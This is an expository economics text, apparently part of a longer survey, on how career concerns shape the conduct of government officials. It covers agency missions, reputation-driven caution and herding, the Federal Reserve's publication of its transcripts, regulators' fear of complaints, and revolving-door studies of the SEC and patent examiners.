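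Part II also concludes that professionalization creates a sense of mission. Members of a profession know which kind of performance their peers will notice, and their peers know what to look for. At the Federal Trade Commission, for example, lawyers stress the law and economists stress the economics. Outsiders can easily find out who is a lawyer and who is an economist, so each can earn full credit from their own profession, even though the split between two goals might make the commission's mission seem fuzzy.

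Part I adds that agencies run by professionals with specific skills and career prospects outside government may perform better and win more autonomy from politicians. The benefit depends on whether the profession rewards what the agency needs. For example, a regulator's lawyers who want to impress other lawyers may write excellent briefs for cases that weren't worth bringing.

### Dividing the work between officials

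An agency can pursue a balanced mission while giving each official only one task, and Part II finds that this specialization raises officials' incentives. In the earlier example, if two officials each divide their effort between two tasks, each task receives 0.71 units of effort in total. If each official instead takes one task, and the market knows who took which, each task receives 1.22 units.

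Holmström and Milgrom had already argued that job design is an important way to control incentives when people have several tasks. For example, if a bonus for output would lead workers to neglect their machines, an employer can give the maintenance to someone else. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) later studied how best to group tasks into jobs.

Specialization can strengthen career incentives even when talent and effort are added rather than multiplied. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, use an additive model and find that joint responsibility for two tasks weakens each person's career incentives compared with sole responsibility. In their model, though, specialization is not always better, because career incentives can be so strong that the burden of the extra effort outweighs the value of what it produces. Joint responsibility then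 helps by weakening those incentives.

Their work also shows how paying for one task affects the rest of a job. A doctor may treat more patients or spend longer with each one. The hospital can count patients and pay for them, but other doctors can better judge the quality of her treatment. The more her reputation for quality matters to her career, the more the hospital has to pay her per patient to keep the same balance between number and quality. A government that pays officials by fixed grades can't adjust their pay this way, so what their audiences notice determines how they balance their tasks.

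Specialization has drawbacks that none of these results measure. Lawyers who win cases and economists who assess them must still agree on which cases to bring, but neither group builds a reputation by giving way to the other.

### Would officials work harder if they disagreed?

A clear mission might reduce effort if officials care about the mission itself. *Heterogeneity in Organizations* (Prasad and Tomaino, 2014) contrasts two US agencies that manage public land. The National Forest Service selects and trains its recruits to share one approach to forestry. The National Park Service must both conserve nature and help people enjoy it, and its staff argue even about whether to cut back trees to improve access to a campsite.

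In Prasad and Tomaino's model, two employees each develop a project that may fail, and the agency may have money for only one successful project. If both employees want the same thing, each benefits when the other's project succeeds, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. If they want different things, they compete for the money. Disagreement therefore increases effort, although some of it goes into projects that the agency's head likes less.

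This conflicts with Part II only if both motives are equally important in the same agency. Officials who work for their reputations need outsiders to know their goals, while those who work for a cause need to believe that nobody else will achieve it. Park Service staff might meet both conditions if colleagues and outside experts knew which of them were conservationists.

### How an agency acquires its mission

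When several missions are possible, officials and the market need a way to settle on the same one. Tirole draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. A law, a constitution or a forceful leader can create one. Wilson found that the US Social Security Administration worked well with the goal of paying benefits on time and accurately, a goal that left little doubt about how to judge its staff.

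Gifford Pinchot did something similar for American forestry. When he took charge in 1898, his office could have confined itself to studying forests and educating people about their uses. Tirole describes how Pinchot instead used training and tight management to make managing forests its mission. In the model's terms, he told foresters what they would have to be good at and everyone else how to recognize a good forester. He may also have changed what foresters cared about, which would have made them work even if nobody judged them. Prasad and Tomaino cite a 1960 study by Herbert Kaufman, who found foresters "too zealous in their conformance" to the service's policy.

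Immediate rewards can also lead officials to favor one mission. The Tennessee Valley Authority's statutes required it to produce power at the lowest cost, and Tirole suggests that officials were more likely to pursue this goal if doing so spared them trouble with Congress. Even a small reward can have a large effect. Kaarbøe and Olsen credit Dewatripont and colleagues with showing that, when talent multiplies effort, an explicit reward can strengthen career incentives instead of replacing them. This result does not hold in the additive model.

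Suppose the official whose employers watch only one task finds even starting work unpleasant, so that her marginal cost of effort is 0.1 + 0.4e. There are then two stable equilibria, with effort of 0 and 1, and a tipping point at about 0.18. If employers expect effort of 0.1, she earns too little credit to make working worthwhile, and she does nothing. If they expect 0.5, she chooses 0.75. Once they expect 0.75, she chooses 0.95, and her effort approaches 1 as they keep updating their expectations.

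Suppose she also gets an immediate benefit worth 0.11 for each unit of performance, perhaps through fewer complaints from Congress. Without career concerns, this benefit would lead her to make an effort of only 0.025. With career concerns, the benefit removes the equilibrium in which she makes no effort. People in the market know that she will make at least some effort, so they give some weight to her results, which raises her effort to about 1.25.

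With the earlier cost of 0.4e, the first moment of work is no burden to her, and the same climb would begin if the market expected even a tiny effort. So complete idleness is a serious possibility mainly in jobs where getting started is a burden.

Immediate pressures can also keep officials from pursuing a mission. Wilson observed that prison officers concentrate on controlling inmates, whatever the official purpose of the prison. Officers are in immediate danger if they lose control of a cell block, whereas neglecting rehabilitation may damage a reputation that will matter to them years later.

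### Why an agency might refuse a new task

Wilson found many agencies that refused new assignments. The economists William Niskanen and Gordon Tullock assumed that officials try to enlarge their agencies or budgets, but such officials would accept almost any task that came with money. Tirole offers a possible explanation for the refusals, based on what officials know about their own talent.

An official who knows that she is very able may want a mission because it lets her prove her talent, whereas one who doesn't know her talent gains nothing from a mission on average, as in the focused equilibrium above. Tirole illustrates this with a model in which officials know their talent and each unit of effort lowers their payoff by 1. With a discount factor of 1, an official of talent θ makes an effort of θ/2 and the market correctly identifies her talent, so her payoff is θ − θ/2, or half her talent.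 Without a mission, she would receive the average wage, θ̄, for no effort, so she prefers the mission only if her talent is more than twice the average.

If average talent is 1, an official with a talent of 3 gains 1.5 from having a mission and 1 from having none. An official with a talent of 1.5 gains only 0.75 from a mission, so she would rather not have one. But if her abler colleagues accept the mission and she doesn't, the market will infer that she has little talent, so she has to accept it too.

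Tirole conjectures that officials will accept tasks they know they are good at and refuse tasks at which they have little idea of their ability. A forester with twenty years' experience may welcome a chance to show what she can do with another forest but refuse a request to run a tourist resort.

Part of the reasoning fits poorly with his own two-task example. In that example, an official who doesn't know her talent bears a cost of 0.30 if the market expects her to concentrate on one task, but only 0.10 if it expects her to divide her effort. Her expected wage is the same in both cases. She should therefore welcome a second task that blurs her mission, because it gives people less reason to expect much of her. She would refuse it only if it added new expectations without relaxing the old ones. An official who knows that she excels at her present task has a better reason to refuse, because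 a blurred mission would make her excellence harder to see.

A mission may also benefit only a few officials. If talent were exponentially distributed, only about one official in seven would be more than twice as able as the average. An agency's leaders may well belong to that minority, and they usually decide whether the agency accepts new work.

Tirole presents the idea as a conjecture and raises two doubts about it. Announcing a mission can mean different things in equilibrium, depending on how the market interprets it, so a full proof is difficult. Agencies may also refuse tasks for simpler reasons, such as fear of closer oversight, a clash of cultures or competition for resources. The refusals Wilson describes are evidence against the view that agencies always want to grow, but they don't show that agencies refuse tasks because of uncertainty about talent.

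### Can the model predict which mission officials will choose?

A theory that allows many missions risks explaining any outcome. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market* (Peirce 1981) made this complaint about Anthony Downs's earlier theory, which sorted officials into types such as "Climbers" and "Zealots". Peirce wrote that these descriptions seem true but "rationalize everything and predict nothing", because an analyst would have to examine each official's psychology before making a forecast. In Tirole's theory all officials want a better job, so an analyst can ignore their personalities but must know what the market expects. That may be equally hard to discover except by watching what officials do.

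In the model, a task can't become a career mission if its results depend too heavily on luck, whatever the law or the head of the agency requires. In the example with a marginal cost of 0.4e, the equilibrium effort on a single task satisfies e² = 2.5 − σε², where σε² is the variance of the noise in that task's results. If the variance is more than 2.5, no positive level of effort is an equilibrium.

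Below that limit, expectations can lead officials to the wrong task. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in task 1 and 2 in task 2. Officials would make an effort of 1.22 if the market watched task 1, but they may settle on task 2 with an effort of 0.71. No official can correct this alone, because the market is not watching task 1.

These two causes of neglect call for different remedies. If diplomats neglect embassy security because its results are mostly luck, the State Department needs to measure it better, for instance by staging mock attacks. If they neglect it only because nobody expects them to care, a credible announcement that promotions will depend on it could be enough. In Holmström's additive model, by contrast, the market learns about talent from every task, whether or not anyone works hard at it. An official who cares only about total effort then concentrates on the task with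 the least noise, regardless of any announcement.

The best evidence for Tirole's version would therefore come from an agency whose mission changed when its audience did, while its staff, their training and the quality of measurement stayed the same. Pinchot's Forest Service is a poor test because he changed the training and management along with the mission. The Federal Trade Commission might offer a better one. If its economists began to look for jobs at law firms instead of universities, and their reports became more like legal briefs though their degrees had not changed, training alone could not explain the change.

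## How does the wish to look competent distort decisions?

The hope of a better job can make a Justice Department lawyer work harder, but it also affects which cases she brings. Good judgment is part of her talent, so each case gives prospective employers new evidence about her. She may choose whatever is safest for her reputation, even when another choice would do the public more good.

### Avoiding a test of talent

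Holmström's first example is a manager who dislikes risk. The manager can see a range of projects and may propose one of them. His superiors can check what he tells them about that project, but they can't see the ones he leaves out. The result doesn't affect his present pay, but it will affect his future pay because success or failure will change the market's estimate of his talent.

The lawyer is in a similar position when she decides whether to propose a case. Suppose prospective employers think there is a 50% chance she is talented, and her next salary will be $200,000 multiplied by that probability. She has found two cases, each with a 60% chance of success. The first depends on skill in court, and the second on documents that almost any lawyer could use.

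| Her choice | Chance of winning if talented | Chance of winning if not | Next salary after a win | Next salary after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case that depends on skill | 90% | 30% | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Case that depends on documents | 65% | 55% | $108,000 | $88,000 |
| No case | – | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Her expected salary is $100,000 in every row, because new evidence doesn't change a well-informed market's opinion on average. If she is indifferent to risk, she may as well propose the case that is best for the department. If she dislikes risk, she would rather report that she found no case worth bringing. The amount the government could recover doesn't matter to her because it affects neither her reputation nor her salary.

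A guaranteed constant salary would solve the problem, but Holmström points out that other employers will offer more to a manager who comes to look very able. Even if a government lawyer's grade fixes her present salary, a law firm can still offer her more. Holmström also suggests that stock options might encourage managers to take worthwhile risks, because options reward success without punishing failure, but an agency has no shares to offer.

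The lawyer wants to avoid evidence about her talent, which isn't the same as avoiding risk for the department. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, note that a manager may even prefer the riskiest project, whatever its expected return, if the market knows how risky each project is. The result of a riskier project depends more on luck, so the market learns less from it about the manager's ability.

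Officials can also avoid a test of their competence by giving simple advice. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, uses the example of health officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who could tell everyone to get vaccinated or specify the medical conditions in which people should. In Davies's model, only a competent expert can identify the right conditions, and the expert doesn't know whether he is competent. In one numerical example, detailed advice is right 70% of the time and simple advice 50%. But detailed advice raises the expert's reputation for competence from 50% to 64% if it proves right and lowers it to 17% if it proves wrong, while simple advice leaves it unchanged. The expert gives simple advice if he fears losing reputation much more than he values gaining it.

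### When only the official knows the odds

In Holmström's second example, the manager doesn't mind risk, but the outcome is even worse because superiors can no longer check what he tells them about a project's chances.

Each project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An untalented manager always has a 50% chance of success. A talented manager's chance is s, which varies from project to project and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The manager learns s before he decides whether to go ahead, but he doesn't know if he is talented. His organization wants him to go ahead whenever s is above 50%.

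Suppose managers do this and the market expects it. The average s among the projects they undertake is then 75%. If the market initially puts the probability that a manager is talented at 0.5, a success raises that probability to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33.

Consider a manager whose project has an s of exactly 50%. He has even odds of success whether or not he is talented, so if he goes ahead, his reputation will average about 0.47. If he does nothing, it stays at 0.5. He expects his reputation to fall if he goes ahead because the market judges his result as if his project were average, and he knows it is worse.

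Given these beliefs, a project helps a manager's reputation only if s is above 75%. Once managers apply that stricter standard, the market comes to expect it. The average s of the projects undertaken rises to 87.5%, a success now raises the manager's reputation to 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.2. Projects with an s between 75% and 87.5% now hurt a manager's reputation too. Each time the market adjusts, managers drop the projects below the new average, which raises the average again. In the only equilibrium, nobody undertakes anything. Holmström compares this to George Akerlof's "lemons" model of the used-car market, in which a similar spiral can end all trade.

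The organization loses every project with an s above 50%. In this example those projects would have earned it an average of 0.125 per manager, or an eighth of the amount at stake in each project.

Holmström gives several reasons why the problem may be less severe in practice. A manager who thinks the market undervalues him may take risks to prove it wrong. If pay rises steeply for the most talented people, the chance of looking exceptional may be worth the risk of looking bad. He also suggests that companies may have detailed and centralized investment procedures partly because they need to evaluate their managers properly.

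### Paying for failure

The complete collapse also depends on managers caring only about their reputations. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) studies an adviser who shares the organization's goals and gains or loses a little when a project succeeds or fails. She recommends some risky projects, but still too few. If she recommends the safe option, the market gets no evidence about her ability, so her reputation doesn't change, and nobody observes the benefits of the projects she didn't propose.

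In their numerical example, a success helps the organization as much as a failure hurts it, so the adviser should recommend any project that she thinks has a better than 50% chance of success. If she followed that rule, a success would raise the probability that she is able from 0.50 to 0.56, and a failure would lower it to 0.40. With a 50% chance of success, her reputation would average 0.48, so she prefers the safe option. She recommends a project only when she is at least about 52.5% confident that it will succeed.

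Lukyanov and colleagues prove that paying the adviser after a failure is a cheaper remedy than a bonus for success. Suppose the organization wants to make recommending a project with a 50% chance of success worth $1,000 more to her. It could pay her $2,000 if the project succeeds or $2,000 if it fails. The risky projects she would then recommend have an average success chance of 62.5%, so the success bonus costs an average of $1,250 per recommendation and the failure payment $750. Most of the success bonuses would reward her for projects she was confident about and would have recommended anyway. In the paper's example, failure payments are about 39% cheaper.

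The organization shouldn't try to remove her caution completely. A project with exactly a 50% chance of success is worth nothing on average, so the organization loses nothing by leaving it out, while a slightly more cautious standard reduces its payments. In the example, the best standard is a confidence of about 50.8%.

Instead of money, the failure payment could be a promise to keep the adviser in her job or not to reduce her responsibilities. An agency could offer this even though it sets salaries by grade. The Justice Department, for instance, could promise that losing an untested type of case won't count against a lawyer's promotion, though an outside law firm might still hold the loss against her.

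Lukyanov and colleagues leave hidden effort out of their model. A lawyer protected from the consequences of losing might prepare less carefully, which would raise the cost of the scheme. They also assume that the adviser doesn't know her own ability. They cite Chen (2015) as showing that if she knows it, she may recommend too many risky projects, and paying for failure would then make the problem worse.

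Internal review that stops some bad projects before they start can provide some of the same protection. If outsiders learn of a veto, they think as badly of the adviser as they would after a failure. If the veto is confidential, they can't tell it from a decision to propose nothing, so she has less to fear from proposing a risky project. But too much protection would make her reckless. In the example, once confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, she applies the 50.8% standard without any failure payment.

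### Copying colleagues

An official can also protect her reputation by copying a colleague. Some imitation is sensible, since a colleague's decision is evidence about what works. But *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their reputations may imitate others even when their own information favors a different choice.

The explanation assumes that talented people tend to reach the same conclusions because they are responding to the same facts, while less talented people make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two regional directors decide in turn whether to adopt a new programme, which has a 50% chance of working. Half of all directors are talented. Talented directors all read the evidence the same way, and their reading is right 80% of the time. The other directors' readings are no better than coin tosses. Neither director knows whether she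 is talented.

The first director gets a favourable reading, which raises the programme's chance of success to 65%, and she adopts it. The second gets an unfavourable reading, which lowers the chance to 50%. If the programme is worth adopting only when its chance of success is above 60%, the second director should reject it. The table gives the probability that the market will think she is talented, assuming it takes her decision as an honest report of her reading.

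| Second director's decision | If the programme works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Reject | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If both directors adopt the programme and it fails, the market allows that both may be talented and were unlucky together. If the second director rejects it and it works, she has made a mistake alone, which is much worse for her, so she adopts it.

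In equilibrium, observers in the market know that the second director would have copied the first whatever her own reading was, so her decision reveals nothing about her talent and her reputation stays at 50%. She still has no reason to reject the programme if they would take a rejection as a sign of an unfavourable reading, because her reputation would then average 33%. The agency therefore loses the information in her reading.

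Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that herding doesn't require talented people to have the same information, except in special cases. Suppose talented directors' readings are independent, and the programme's initial chance of working is 60%. One favourable and one unfavourable reading cancel out, so the chance is still 60% when the second director decides. Her average reputation is 48% if she adopts the programme and 42% if she rejects it. She wants people to think she read the evidence correctly, so she sides with the more likely outcome. If the initial chance were exactly 50%, the two choices would be equally good for her.

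Officials who know how able they are may exaggerate their disagreement with others to appear clever or confident, according to theories by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, and by Gilat Levy. Newcomers probably know less about their own ability, so they should be more likely to conform. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus forecast, which is consistent with this prediction.

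### When outsiders see the decision before the result

Outsiders often learn what an official has decided long before they can tell whether she was right. Prat's *The wrong kind of transparency* (2005) distinguishes between information about an official's actions and information about their consequences. When outsiders can see her actions, she may ignore useful private information and do what they would expect an able official to do.

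Suppose a standard policy is right 70% of the time and an unusual one is right the other 30%. Half of the officials are talented and always read the evidence correctly. The others read it correctly 75% of the time, and nobody knows which officials are talented. If all officials follow their own readings, they make the right decision 87.5% of the time.

An official whose reading favours the unusual policy has a 75% chance of being right, so the public would want her to follow it. But talented officials get such a reading only 30% of the time, while the others get one 40% of the time because they sometimes misread. If outsiders see only her decision, choosing the unusual policy lowers their estimate of the probability that she is talented from 50% to 43%, and choosing the standard policy raises it to 54%. All officials therefore choose the standard policy, and the share of right decisions falls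 to 70%.

Outsiders also can no longer tell who is talented, because talented and untalented officials now make the same decisions. According to Prat, this behaviour both worsens decisions and makes able officials harder to select. Elected officials who do what voters already favour cause similar problems.

If outsiders could see only whether the policy worked, the official would follow her reading, because being right would be the only way to look talented. She would also follow it if they could see both the decision and the result. Prat finds that transparency about decisions and transparency about results complement each other, so publishing decisions is safer if people can also judge the results. The harm depends on which officials tend to receive unusual readings. If talented officials received them more often than others, publishing decisions would encourage officials to choose unusual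 policies.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its debates

The US Federal Reserve accidentally provided a test of these ideas. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn the debates into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

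*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares meetings before and after this discovery, using transcripts of 149 meetings held between August 1987 and January 2006, when Greenspan was chairman. The five-year delay makes the case a good test of career concerns, because members had little reason to use such old transcripts to influence financial markets, but what they said could still affect their reputations as experts.

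Each meeting included two main discussions. In the first, members gave views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had to improvise more. Hansen and colleagues expected publication to encourage members to prepare better for the first discussion and conform more in the second.

They counted each member's words, statements, questions and use of numbers. They also used a statistical method to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. They selected the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan, then measured how widely each member ranged over those topics and how closely the member's choice of topics matched the committee's average.

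After November 1993 the meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more quantitative. Changes in the economy could also have affected what members discussed, so Hansen and colleagues compared how less experienced and more experienced members changed. Both groups faced the same economy, but the less experienced members had more to gain from impressing people who didn't yet know how able they were.

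Relative to their experienced colleagues, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion they spoke less often, covered a narrower range of topics, stayed closer to what their colleagues were discussing and used less of the language associated with dissent. Publication seems to have made them more diligent but also more conformist.

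To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about, using a method similar to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

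The evidence that publication changed newcomers' behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it improved policy. A newcomer may persuade colleagues to discuss a topic without helping them set a better interest rate. Comparing newcomers with other members would also miss any effect that was the same for everyone, such as all members becoming equally afraid to disagree with the chairman.

Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013 and regional presidents cast 241, but governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. Calomiris argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meetings. The timing fits the publication of transcripts, but these totals alone can't separate the effect of publication from that of other changes in the committee.

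Private negotiation probably doesn't explain the changes in newcomers' speech. Greenspan visited the governors individually in the week before a meeting but had fewer chances to talk informally with the regional presidents, and the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the presidents.

### Keeping critics quiet

Some mistakes attract more complaints than others. If a regulator sets an electricity company's prices too low, the company will complain loudly. If she sets them too high, the company will say nothing, and its customers may never find out. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that regulators who want to do a good job may still be too generous because they fear criticism. The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" for this kind of behaviour in 1972.

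In Leaver's model, a regulator can be tough and open a review to cut a company's prices, or be generous and do nothing. She should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, while the regulator has only imperfect information about them. She knows her own ability, but the people who judge her don't. The company announces that it will publicize her mistake if she is wrongly tough and stay silent if she is generous.

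Suppose that half of all regulators are able and read costs correctly 90% of the time, and the rest do so 60% of the time. If they all follow their readings, a tough decision that proves right raises a regulator's reputation, meaning the probability that she is able, from 50% to 60%. One that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%, because nobody learns whether it was right. A regulator who thinks costs are low can therefore expect a reputation of 56% from being tough if she is able, but only 44% if she is less able, so the less able regulator is tempted to be generous.

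Less able regulators can't all give in to this temptation every time, because toughness would then prove ability, and they would want to be tough too. If they care enough about their reputations, in equilibrium they follow their readings some of the time and are otherwise generous. Prices are then too high on average, and the bias grows as reputation matters more to them. The bias disappears if outsiders never learn the truth about decisions, and also if they always do, since a generous mistake would then harm a reputation as much as a tough one.

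Leaver tested this theory against the idea of regulatory capture, in which companies win over regulators with bribes or favours. The two theories predict opposite effects of longer terms of office. Under capture, a longer term gives a company more time to build a corrupt relationship, so the regulator should open fewer reviews when costs fall. In Leaver's model, a regulator with a longer term should open more reviews, because she has more years to enjoy the satisfaction of a good decision and her next job is further away, which makes her reputation matter less to her by comparison.

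The data cover 99 private electricity companies in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990. Leaver estimates that extending commissioners' terms from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose operating costs had recently fallen most, and there was no increase for those whose costs had risen most. The published version, Leaver (2009), also finds that longer terms were associated with more reviews and lower household bills.

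The effect on bills was small. An extra year in office was associated with a price reduction of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 a year for an average household, but this assumes the household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. A household using 10,000 would save about $7.

The records don't consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review. Companies usually ask because they want higher prices, so the fall in bills makes it unlikely that their requests explain the result. Experience is a more serious alternative explanation, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn how to conduct reviews. Leaver tested this in eleven states that shortened their commissioners' terms. The share of companies under review fell by about 20 percentage points immediately after the change, whereas a loss of experience would have reduced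 it gradually. The data contain no direct measure of complaints or of commissioners' fear of them, so they are clearer evidence against capture than for Leaver's own explanation.

Leaver recommends longer terms and fewer appointments of mid-career professionals who still have peers and employers to impress. Governments could also help consumer groups expose overly generous decisions, or pay for independent audits that publicize good decisions as well as bad ones. She does not recommend jobs for life, because some regulators may be open to bribery as well as afraid of criticism, and a very long term could remove the fear but make the bribery worse.

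## Do officials regulate with their next employer in mind?

The regulators in Leaver's model are too generous to electricity companies because they fear complaints. A regulator may also be generous to a company because she hopes to work for it. People often move between regulatory agencies and the industries they regulate, which economists call the revolving door. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* includes figures from Shive and Forster (2017), who found that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had a director or senior executive who used to work at the Federal Reserve or a similar agency.

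One prediction is that a regulator who hopes for a job at a company will go easy on it. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a well-paid later job an implicit bribe, which companies can offer where open bribes are too dangerous. The opposite prediction is that she will learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them strictly, because employers will pay for that skill.

### A favour or a display of skill

The same official can have both motives. Suppose a regulator is inspecting one of ten banks that might later hire her. If she is strict, she will look more able, and the other nine banks will offer her $5,000 a year more. The bank she is inspecting will resent it and offer $30,000 less. If all ten are equally likely to hire her, being strict raises her expected salary by $1,500. But if there is a 30% chance that she will join the bank she is inspecting, being strict lowers it by $5,500. The two effects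 cancel out when that chance is about 14%. She therefore has reason to be strict with most banks and lenient with the one she expects to join.

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) explains why a government might want to let regulators take jobs in the industry they regulate. If companies hire former regulators for their technical knowledge, regulators will acquire more of it while in office, which also makes them better at regulating. Even if regulators learn nothing useful in office, companies may treat tough enforcement as a sign of ability. Regulators then work harder to look able, as in Holmström's model. The most able regulators are likely to leave, but the agency still gains from the extra effort.

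Che argues that even some corruption can help an agency learn of violations. Suppose a regulator who can't profit from what she finds uncovers and reports 20% of violations. If she could trade her silence for a job, she might search harder and uncover 50%. If half of the attempted deals fell through and she reported those violations, the agency would learn of 25%, up from 20%. The argument works only if enough deals fail, because a regulator whose deals always succeeded would report nothing.

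In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) studies how a regulator's later employment can affect a company's investment. Once an electricity company has built a power station, a regulator can cut prices to little more than the running costs, and a company that expects this won't build. Both sides could do better by rewarding each other for past restraint. But if the managers and the regulator leave office at the same time, neither has anything to fear afterwards, and Salant finds that the company has very little incentive to invest. If their terms overlap instead, or the regulator may later work for the company, each side can respond to what the other did earlier, and the industry can perform better. Customers may therefore gain from a regulator's generosity, so evidence that she was lenient doesn't show harm without evidence that her decisions were worse.

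A future job may also affect how much risk a regulator lets a company take. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) compares the job to a financial option, which gains value when a company does very well but can't fall below zero when it does badly. Suppose a cautious bank would pay a regulator $20,000 more than her government salary. If the bank took more risk, there would be a 50% chance that it could pay her $60,000 more and a 50% chance that it couldn't hire her. She can stay in government if the bank fails, so the risky strategy is worth $30,000 to her on average, a calculation that leaves out the losses to depositors.

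The two motives predict different patterns in the data:

| Comparison | If officials seek favour | If officials display skill |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who later join the industry, compared with those who stay | More lenient | Stricter or more accurate |
| An official's treatment of her later employer, compared with other firms | More lenient | No difference |
| Years when private jobs are plentiful | More leniency | More effort |
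| After a new limit on later jobs | Less leniency | Less effort |

The first comparison is the easiest to make but the hardest to interpret, because officials who leave may be more capable than those who stay, or more sympathetic to business. Either difference could affect their work even if they never thought about their next job.

### Do strict regulators get private jobs?

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking regulator to track their job moves between 1988 and 2013. They measured enforcement by counting the most severe public orders against banks, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, by agency, state and year. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector where and when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if banks gave jobs in return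 for leniency. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times, and the link with enforcement was about six times as strong for joining as for leaving.

Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" view, in which people join a regulator to learn the rules and leave when banks will pay most for that knowledge. Weak banks could explain the extra hiring, since more people join regulators when local banks are failing. But regulators' staff usually find it harder to move to the private sector in bad times, so weak banks are a less convincing explanation for the extra departures.

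The CVs don't show how any individual treated any bank. A regulator could have been lenient with her next employer while her agency as a whole was strict. Banks under regulatory orders may also need former regulators to help them comply, regardless of how those people acted in office. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". Schooling could also do harm, because regulators may favour needlessly complex rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

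*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) uses court records to study 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of them had joined private law firms. The study measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. It did not count wins because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement could result from either weak or strong enforcement.

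Lawyers who later joined private firms differed little from the others overall, although they won larger damages in cases with any damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. For a lawyer whose next firm had defended one more case in the sample, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. These firms have the most use for knowledge of the SEC, so the pattern supports the idea that lawyers enforce the rules aggressively to show future employers their skill.

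There was also some sign of favours. Among lawyers who joined such firms, some measures of enforcement were weaker for those based in Washington, who had better access to senior SEC officials, and for those whose new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Employers may value connections more than a record of toughness in those jobs.

Another explanation is that good lawyers get both better results and better job offers. deHaan and colleagues allowed for education and experience, and they point out that if ability were the whole explanation, lawyers who joined other firms should have been tougher too. That argument is incomplete, because firms that specialize in SEC cases may be better at recognizing good SEC lawyers. deHaan and colleagues also suggest that whether ability or effort explains the results may not matter for policy, because the SEC gets tough enforcement either way. But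 it does matter when deciding whether to restrict later jobs. If ability explains the results, a restriction wouldn't reduce the effort of lawyers already at the SEC, though it might make able lawyers less willing to join.

A larger gap is that the data begin only once the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer could do a prospective employer's client a bigger favour by never bringing the case, but the data don't cover this because the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but didn't charge.

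### Going easy on one employer

Patent examiners are useful to study because they make many similar decisions about many firms. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet of the office's letters prominently names the examiner and the law firm, so a firm knows which examiner helped or hindered it.

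In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked patent examiners' decisions to the examiners' later employers. Their July 2024 revision covers just over one million applications, of which examiners granted 63%. Examiners who later became patent practitioners approved applications from their future employer 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than otherwise expected. The lower figure comes from comparing how each examiner treated different firms and adjusting for each firm's usual success rate, so neither an examiner's general leniency nor a law firm's general quality can explain it.

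Examiners were also more lenient toward firms they might have joined but didn't. Their approval rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their next employer. The advantage for future employers was 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth, compared with 7.4 points in weak years.

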